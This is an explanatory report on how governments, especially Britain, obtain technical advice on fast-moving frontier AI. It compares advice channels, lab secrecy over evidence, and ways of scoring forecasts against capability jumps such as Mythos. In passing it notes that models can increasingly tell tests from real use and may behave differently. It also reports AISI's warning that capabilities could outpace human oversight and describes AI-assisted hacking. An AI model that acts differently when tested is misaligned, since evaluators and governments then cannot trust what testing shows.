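# How Governments Get Technical Advice on Fast-Moving AI Capabilities

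## Why governments depend on others to know what AI can do

Governments get technical advice on artificial intelligence from chief scientific advisers, expert councils, diplomats who deal with the technology industry, personal advisers to leaders, state testing institutes, people on loan from AI companies, and international scientific panels. Each is an advice channel, a standing route by which technical judgment reaches ministers or officials. Ministers need such channels in every technical field because few ministers are scientists. In AI, they also need them because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and hold most of the evidence about them.

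The systems that matter most here are general-purpose models, which can write text and code, produce images, answer expert questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment that world leaders requested at a 2023 summit, reports that developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Those costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Independent researchers therefore cannot build a comparable model to check what a company says about its product.

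### Four kinds of evidence

Published research papers and benchmarks are the most open evidence of what AI can do. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models on a fixed set of tasks. Anyone can read the results, but they are easy to misread. Bengio and colleagues note that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer using shortcuts, and that a benchmark stops distinguishing good models from better ones once most models score near the top.

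A second kind of evidence comes from using a model after its release. An official with a subscription can try it, and researchers can study it in bulk. This catches problems that benchmarks miss. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. But governments get this evidence only after the public has the model, and the company keeps the fullest record of how people use it.

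Testing a model before its release, known as pre-deployment testing, gives governments earlier notice of what it can do. The lab does much of this testing, and outsiders take part when the lab lets them. When the UK government founded its testing body in 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. That body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has since gained a good deal of access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to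 receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

However, this access depends on goodwill. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. Even with access, testers can miss a dangerous ability because models can increasingly tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

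The last kind of evidence is a company's internal data: how it trained a model, what went wrong, how unreleased models perform, and how much work its staff now give them. Leading companies also run in-house systems more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders can see this material only with the company's permission. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to non-public records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News (2026) reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help other developers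 speed up. That is a reasonable concern, but ministers relying on the conclusions cannot inspect that evidence.

Even AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the companies train their top models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of the models they run in-house, but concedes that companies might treat the list as the most they need to reveal. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without a view into development, officials might not know a catastrophically dangerous model existed until a company had trained and released it.

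The evidence that a government can get most easily is the least useful for predicting the near future. The first signs of a capability jump, a gain large or sudden enough to upset plans based on the previous trend, will usually appear in records that only the AI company holds.

### Why AI strains ordinary scientific advice

A conventional science adviser gathers published research, consults experts in the field, and reports their views to ministers. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* quotes John Beddington, who held the UK post from 2008 to 2013, describing it as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". David King, one of his predecessors, met the prime minister at least once a day through the six weeks of the 2001 foot-and-mouth crisis. The pressure was severe, but no company owned the virus, so scientists did not need a company's permission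 to study it.

Published research on AI capabilities quickly goes out of date because the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to pass. When the first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person under 10 minutes. By the second edition, in February 2026, they could complete some that would take a person about half an hour. An official still relying on the first figure would then have been wrong by a factor of three, through no fault of the adviser who supplied it.

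Much AI research is also never published. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls the most influential developers "extremely opaque" on critical topics. An adviser can partly make up for this by talking to people who have seen the unpublished work, but those people may have a conflict of interest because they work for the developers.

Many AI experts work for the labs, or did until recently. AISI recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but other employers can pay much more. Its staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his shares after taking the job. Governments can deal with financial conflicts like his directly, but it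 is harder to deal with an outlook that staff share with the industry. A shared outlook is one way regulatory capture, in which a public body drifts into serving the industry it oversees, can begin.

### The channels compared

A chief scientific adviser is a senior scientist who advises a government or department on scientific evidence in all fields, including AI. The UK government's chief scientific adviser leads a network of departmental advisers, and the Institute for Government notes that no statute defines the role. Expert councils share the work among several people, usually part-time members from universities, business and public life. Examples are the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the UK AI Council.

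Tech ambassadors are, in effect, diplomats posted to an industry. Denmark created the first such post in 2017, reasoning that large technology companies had come to matter to foreign policy the way some states do. A personal adviser works for one leader and has influence for as long as that leader listens. Advisers can hold other jobs at the same time. Jade Leung, for example, was AISI's chief technology officer while advising Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI. In September 2026, under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, the Cabinet Office announced her appointment as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

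Government testing institutes employ technical staff to examine models directly. AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million of public money. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (The Next Web, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

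People on secondment work for government temporarily while still employed by another organisation, sometimes an AI company. Those from AI companies bring recent knowledge of how a lab works and have a job there to return to. International scientific panels pool expertise across countries. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report*, but its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and an independent writing team decided the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the report.

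The table gives the usual position for each channel; individual cases vary.

| Channel | Access to models | Technical staff | Speed | Legal powers | Who appoints | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientific adviser (UK) | Released models; more on request | Own office and a network of departmental advisers | Daily in a crisis; slower for reviews | None; no statute defines the post | Prime minister | Cabinet secretary and prime minister |
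| Expert council | Released models, plus what members know from their jobs | Part-time members and a small secretariat | Months to years | Advice only | Ministers or legislators | The body that set it up |
| Tech ambassador | Company briefings and meetings | Mainly diplomats | Days | None over companies | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry |
| Personal adviser | Depends on personal contacts | Often one person | Hours to days | None | The leader | The leader |
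| AISI (UK) | Unreleased models, with company consent | About 100 employees | Days, once it has a model | Cannot compel access | Government | Science department; also writes to the prime minister |
| CAISI (US) | Unreleased models, with company consent | Much smaller than AISI | Around release | No statute of its own as of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Commerce Department; informally a White House office |
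| Secondee | What the employer and host both allow | One specialist | Same pace as the host team | Only those of the host team | Host department, with the employer's agreement | Host department |
| International panel | Mostly published evidence | Over 100 experts for the 2026 report | About a year per edition | None | Governments nominate advisers | Governments and the public |

The column on legal powers is nearly empty, which partly explains the column on access. When a government has seen an unreleased model, it has generally been because a company agreed to show it. There is also a trade-off between speed and depth. A personal adviser can reach a leader the same afternoon but cannot test much alone. A panel of a hundred experts can assess an entire literature, but its report may come out after the models covered are out of date.

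### Three jobs and two questions

Advice can describe what AI does now, forecast what it will do, or recommend a policy. These require different skills and fail in different ways. Another test can show within days that a description is wrong, but only later events can show whether a forecast was right. Measurement alone can't settle whether a government should follow a recommendation, because that also depends on what the government values and how much risk it will accept.

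In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a summary of his book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke classifies experts by how they affect a decision-maker's choices. The pure scientist stays out of policy, the science arbiter answers factual questions, the issue advocate tries to narrow the options, often to one, and the honest broker clarifies or widens them. Pielke accepts open advocacy but warns against stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a preferred policy as a scientific finding. This is easy to do with AI. "This model is too dangerous to release" sounds like a test result, but it combines a measurement with a judgment about acceptable risk, and a minister will struggle to separate the two if the measurement is private.

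Pielke also thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals, because any one person has biases and rarely knows everything relevant. That seems right, although the extra months a committee takes are a bigger drawback in AI than in most fields.

On 28 November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The next day, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". It also forecast, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. On 30 November, Burnham quoted the forecast to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G-20 agreement on AI in 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Within two days he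 had heard from the state's own testers and from two of the companies whose models they test, and it would be hard to say afterwards which of them had shaped his view.

Because of that difficulty, it is worth judging every channel of advice on both accuracy and independence. Accuracy here means whether the advisers saw capability jumps coming. Independence means how little they relied on AI companies' account of what AI can do, which risks matter and which remedies are reasonable. The two need separate assessment because an adviser with no stake in the answer can still get it wrong.

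But an independent adviser can be wrong because they lack evidence. A professor with no ties to any lab, working carefully from published benchmarks and commercially available models, is studying weaker systems than those the labs already run, and so may well underestimate what is coming.

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak at Downing Street. Sunak later told reporters, in an account carried by The Star, that they had warned him AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. All three stood to gain if governments believed their products were momentous, but they were right about the pace of progress. By May 2026 AISI was finding that models could work through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Being right about the pace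 does not support whatever remedies they favoured. Inside knowledge also does not guarantee foresight, since Sunak recalled that the pace was "surprising even to them".

Companies can also err towards reassurance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could make this judgment because it had read a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the general approach "trust but verify", which means using what developers know about their own technology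 while making sure that someone else can check it. For now, outsiders can check only the models and records that companies agree to show them.

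## How to judge whether an adviser saw a capability jump coming

Evaluators need a list of the events an adviser should have foreseen before they can credit the adviser with foresight or blame them for lacking it. The table lists six capability jumps since 2020, with the date the public learned of each and the ability an adviser would have had to name in a useful warning.

| Jump | Date | What changed | What a useful warning would have named |
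|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | One OpenAI model wrote fluent text and attempted new tasks from a few examples | A single text model doing many jobs without retraining |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | November 2022 and March 2023 | A free chatbot reached the public, then a model that passed professional exams | Mass use of chatbots; exam-level professional knowledge |
| Reasoning models | September to December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 and o3 worked through long chains of steps before answering | Large gains in maths and code from more computing per answer |
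| Long-running software agents | 2025 | The software tasks that the best models could finish half the time grew from under two hours of human work to about five | Agents doing half a day's programming unaided |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | An Anthropic model became much better at turning software flaws into working attacks | Automated attack-writing, and how long defenders had to patch |
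| Famous mathematics problems | 2026 | AI helped solve long-standing open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November | New proofs of problems that had defeated specialists |

Judging predictions against a model's public release date makes advisers with inside knowledge seem better at forecasting than they are. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. An employee who described the model to a minister that winter would have been giving useful information about an existing model rather than a forecast.

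Another difficulty with including ChatGPT is that OpenAI had already sold developers access to closely related models, so an adviser could have tried most of its abilities months earlier. Few people guessed how quickly the public would take to a free version with a chat window.

### The test

An adviser anticipated a jump if, before it happened, they made a statement that named the ability, gave a date or a probability, and reached someone who could act on it. Finding a new ability in a finished model just before release is early detection rather than anticipation. It can give a government days or weeks to respond, but rarely enough time to train staff or pass a law.

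An adviser's forecast has to describe the ability specifically enough that two people reading it later would agree on whether it came true. The probability does not have to be high. A one-in-ten chance that criminals will have an automated hacker within a year would justify a good deal of preparation, and an adviser who gave that figure would have done the job even if criminals had no such tool by the end of the year.

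The usual proof that a warning reached government is a letter, minutes, or a report addressed to it. Secret advice leaves no public trace, so the lack of a record is weaker evidence against an adviser than a failed forecast.

The test can be applied to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. On 14 January 2026, she predicted how capable AI would be at software tasks by the end of the year. She used METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. As Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

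Her prediction qualifies as a forecast because it has a date, an ability and probabilities, so anyone can score it. However, she published it on a blog, and nothing in her account suggests that it reached a minister, so it doesn't qualify as advice to government.

Cotra's January forecast began to look too low within weeks. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra concluded that 24 hours was no longer plausible for December and raised her guess to over 100 hours. By November recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. That is roughly 40 hours, which is at the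 upper end of her January range and well below her revised guess. METR had changed its task set by then, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that her first forecast was better than she came to think.

Suppose she had written that AI coding agents would become far more capable in 2026. Readers would have judged that prediction correct in February and again in November, and only a halt in progress could have counted against it. Government scenarios tend to be vague in the same way. "AI may pose growing cyber risks in the coming years" is consistent both with Mythos appearing in April 2026 and with nothing like it appearing before 2035. After the event, people read details into the sentence that it didn't contain.

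Hindsight also inflates an adviser's record because people forget the false alarms. Scoring every forecast corrects for this. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose an adviser gives a 90% chance of a jump in hacking capability every year for five years, and it happens only in the fifth. Four misses at 0.81 and one hit at 0.01 average 0.65. A colleague who said 20% every year scores 0.16, although people will remember the first adviser for predicting the jump. A minister may still want to prepare for a 20% risk, but an adviser who rounds it up to 90% takes that decision away from the minister.

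### What forecasters outside government expected

Hindsight can be unfair to advisers too, because a jump tends to look inevitable afterwards. Comparing their predictions with those of well-informed outsiders at the time is fairer.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation over four months, with incentives for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, thirty days before ChatGPT came out.

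By the time of the institute's later review, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7.2% |
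| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Four related questions are weak evidence that a government should listen to specialists, and across all the resolved questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

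In one study, individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer councils to lone advisers, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result may not fully apply to AI. Still, a sensible minimum is that an adviser's forecasts were at least as accurate as the trend rule's.

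### Extending the METR trend

METR's time horizon is the AI trend that people most often extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases it on 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Another task, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes a person eight hours.

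Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, 2,529 hours in all. The researchers then ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time a human takes. σ converts any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A larger β means the chance of success falls more sharply as tasks get longer.

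The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if this rate continued, models would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

An official could have extended the long-run trend, a doubling every 207 days, from o3 to November 2026, which gives a horizon of about 13 hours. But Kwa and colleagues had also found that the 2024 models alone were doubling every 143 days, and that rate gives about 31 hours. The work week that Faisal reports is much closer to the second figure, and anyone who trusted the long-run trend would have been low by a factor of three. The evidence for the faster rate was public in 2025, although it rested on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*,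 a post on the forum LessWrong. Choosing between the two rates took judgment, and an adviser could have helped with that.

The measure is also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours or do any two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from people new to the task, such as new hires. On repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. For models to succeed 80% of the time, tasks must be four to six times shorter than the stated horizon.

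Critics have tested both the slope of the trend and the individual points on it. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A rapid rise within the 2-to-30-minute range would have made the improvement in AI look larger than it was.

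A larger dispute is over how far the results apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours was converted from another index, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The direction of the gap is harder to dismiss, because METR has found something similar.

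*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the trend is a better guide to work a computer can check, such as whether a hacking attempt succeeded, than to work that depends on judgment. A minister worried about cyber attacks should take it more seriously than one planning to replace policy staff.

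### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best measured figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5.

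On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April, so nearly all the progress that the panel expected by December had happened before the survey began. The panellists were trying to predict something that had partly happened already, but they didn't have the measurement. A government adviser relying on published results would have been in the same position.

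The panel's longer forecasts are less useful to a minister. For artificial general intelligence, the institute asked about a system that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for years. The panel has also been slow to revise its broader expectations. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06.

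Experts underestimated progress in mathematics by more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, and each carried a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over the years, 60% by 2040 amounts to about 6% in the first year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was solved that year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, so scores on that test can rise little further and will give little warning of the next jump.

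No government advisory channel deserves much blame for missing an event that specialists gave a 6% chance. But a channel that had said such an event was quite possible within two years would deserve real credit, even if it never named the problem.

### How large was the Mythos jump?

People can disagree about the size of a jump even after it has happened. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it claimed a leap both in finding software flaws and in turning known flaws into working attacks. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two claims.

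The gain in exploitation was clear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the same index.

The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws was mixed. In May 2026 the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models to organisations securing their software, so companies were searching far harder than before. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, and raised four false alarms, but earlier AI tools had already checked that code. Epoch AI thought Mythos's practical advantage in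 finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

Part of the public argument came from people testing different models. Some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos, about level with GPT-5.5, and some relied on benchmarks where both models were already near the maximum score. AISI, which tested the April version, called it a "step up" in a field that was already improving fast, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a break in the trend once one allowed for its greater size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models effectively was. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video about the danger days after the announcement, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated it, as he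 wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

These distinctions affect how to judge an adviser's record. An adviser who warned in 2025 that AI would soon write working attacks identified the ability that jumped, while one who warned that it would soon find flaws in software was describing something models could already do fairly well. An adviser who extended the exploitation trend would have expected Mythos's level around November 2026. That forecast would have been respectable and would have justified starting to patch critical systems in 2025, but a minister who treated November as a deadline would have been about seven months late.

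## Chief scientific advisers: the British office and its counterparts

Britain has had a chief scientific adviser for the whole of government since 1966, when Prime Minister Harold Wilson appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. Earlier prime ministers had relied on their own advisers, most famously Churchill, whose wartime adviser Frederick Lindemann was controversial in Whitehall. According to the Institute for Government, Wilson wanted the post as part of modernising the civil service.

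Angela McLean is the UK government's chief scientific adviser. She is a mathematical biologist who models how infections spread, and she was previously chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. Rishi Sunak chose her after an open competition, according to Times Higher Education's *Oxford professor Angela McLean named UK chief scientific adviser* (2023), and she started in April 2023 as the first woman in the role. A 2026 conference listing, Falling Walls' *Angela McLean*, still gives her that title. Her predecessor, Patrick Vallance, served for five years and came from medicine, as did the two advisers before him. None of them was an AI specialist, and the job doesn't require one, since the same person has to advise on epidemics, floods and nerve agents.

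### How the British system works

The adviser runs the Government Office for Science, which answers ministers' questions and carries out longer studies of the future. It is semi-autonomous but has always sat inside a department, most recently the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Computer Weekly called "now-defunct" after a reshuffle in July 2026. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy welcomes appointment of new Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, McLean joined that department's executive team in 2023. She was therefore helping to manage the department responsible for AI policy while giving independent advice on the same subject. Such closeness to ministers is a different problem from dependence on AI companies, and probably a milder one.

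Most ministries have a chief scientific adviser of their own, as do the three devolved governments and bodies such as the Met Office. McLean helps to recruit them and sets their objectives, and the network meets every week. She also works with each department's top civil servant on outside reviews of how well the department uses scientific evidence. The network suits AI in one respect, because hospitals, schools and the armed forces will use it differently, and each has an adviser who knows the setting. But a network of generalists may have no one who can answer a question about an unreleased model.

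In an emergency, the adviser attends COBR, the government's crisis committee, and co-chairs the group of scientists that supports it. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the adviser had to work with a smaller group of experts who held security clearance. A similar group could handle an AI company's confidential test results, but the company would still have to agree to share them, because clearance gives access only to government files.

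The office also contributes to the National Risk Register, a list of plausible worst cases with at least a one in 20,000 chance of happening in Britain within five years. A sudden improvement in automated hacking would have met this low threshold years ago. But the register is built around events, such as an accident or an attack, and a new model may make several emergencies more likely without being an emergency itself when it is released. The 2023 edition dealt with AI separately, as a chronic risk.

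The Council for Science and Technology, a group of part-time members that reports to the prime minister, sits alongside the office. Its two chairs are McLean and John Browne, a former chief executive of BP, according to an attendance list (Council for Science and Technology, 2025). The members include academics such as the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, as well as investors and company founders.

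### How a question becomes advice

The government's description of the post calls for "proactive and demand-led" advice, meaning the adviser can offer it unasked as well as when ministers request it. In practice, the office or the council agrees a topic, gathers published evidence, consults experts and drafts a paper, which goes to ministers and, some time later, to the public.

*CST advice on growth and global leadership in photonics* (2026), a letter from the Council for Science and Technology about the technology of generating and controlling light, shows the pace of such advice. Council members agreed late in 2025 to carry on finalising the letter, sent it on 19 February 2026 and published it on 9 March. In it they mention that they had also met the prime minister's special advisers.

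*Photonics* (2026), a letter from the Council for Science and Technology, recommended that government use public procurement to support domestic firms. Its evidence pack came from the Photonics Leadership Group, which represents the industry that would benefit. The council published the pack alongside the letter, so anyone can check how much the letter drew on it. It is much harder for outsiders to trace the influence of a briefing from an AI company.

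### What the office said about AI

In November 2016, when Mark Walport was chief scientific adviser, the Government Office for Science published its first substantial report on modern AI, a short introduction for officials titled *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making*. Walport's staff worked mainly from existing research and from public studies then under way, including one on machine learning by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. They described AI as a way of finding patterns in data and using them to make predictions, and considered the effects of government and business relying on those predictions. They expected better services and higher productivity, but also some disruption to jobs and problems with biased results, accountability for machines' decisions, and the use of personal data.

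The 2016 report was right about that last group of problems. In August 2020 the Home Office dropped a tool for sorting visa applications after campaigners brought a legal challenge alleging that it discriminated by nationality. That month ministers also abandoned a formula that had lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades proposed by teachers in England. Neither tool was advanced, but an official who had read the report would have recognised what was going wrong.

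Nothing in the report would have prepared a minister for a general-purpose model like GPT-3, which arrived three and a half years later. It is hard to blame Walport for this, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, until June 2017. The report gave a sound description of AI in 2016, but it made no dated forecast of new abilities, so its foresight cannot be judged.

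Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, announced Vallance's review of regulation for digital technologies on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Treasury published it on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Public access to AI therefore changed greatly in the four months the review took.

Vallance worked with the technology investor Matt Clifford and Priya Lakhani, who ran an AI education company. The review's title, *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, showed what sort of answer the Treasury wanted. His nine recommendations included that regulators set up a shared "sandbox" within six months, where companies could try out AI products under supervision. He also wanted government to settle how copyright law applies to generative AI in a way that let developers mine text and images, and he warned against regulating new technologies too early.

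Hunt accepted all nine of Vallance's recommendations on the day of publication, but the results fell short. Plans for a voluntary code on copyright collapsed in early 2024 when the two sides couldn't agree. Regulators opened a pilot advice service for AI firms in April 2024, later than Vallance had wanted and more modest than the sandbox he had proposed.

The review treated generative AI chiefly as an industry that Britain might win or lose. Ten weeks after it came out, the heads of three frontier labs told Sunak in Downing Street about threats to national security, and by the autumn he was hosting a summit on AI safety. Nobody had asked Vallance about those risks, so it would be unfair to say he had missed them. A government can limit what an independent adviser covers by choosing the question. In this case the question reflected an interest in growth, and both of the outside experts shared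 that interest.

The office's best attempt at looking ahead was *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which it published under McLean in October 2023, a week before the summit. Staff reviewed the research and consulted experts from government, universities, industry and civil society. They identified five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. They then combined different outcomes for each into five scenarios for 2030.

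| Scenario | Picture of 2030 | How it compares with late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source agents can plan and carry out complex tasks, and cause serious harm through accidents and misuse | Capable agents came early, and the strongest came from closed labs |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems automate work in some sectors, and a public backlash follows | The best systems are much less narrow |
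| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems are in use, and authorities struggle to contain misuse | Misuse is a real problem, but the best systems are well beyond moderate |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches what looks like general AI, and people rely on it without knowing if it will stay under control | Experts do not agree that anyone has built general AI |
| AI Disappoints | Progress slows and many users lose interest | Wrong about progress |

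The opening scenario comes closest to a real warning. It described agents in the late 2020s that could break a task into steps and learn new skills along the way, and it included AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and public services. By 2025 agents could do half a day's programming unaided. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, The Straits Times reported. However, the scenario wrongly attributed the danger to the release of a powerful model that anyone could download. Mythos came from Anthropic, which kept it from the public.

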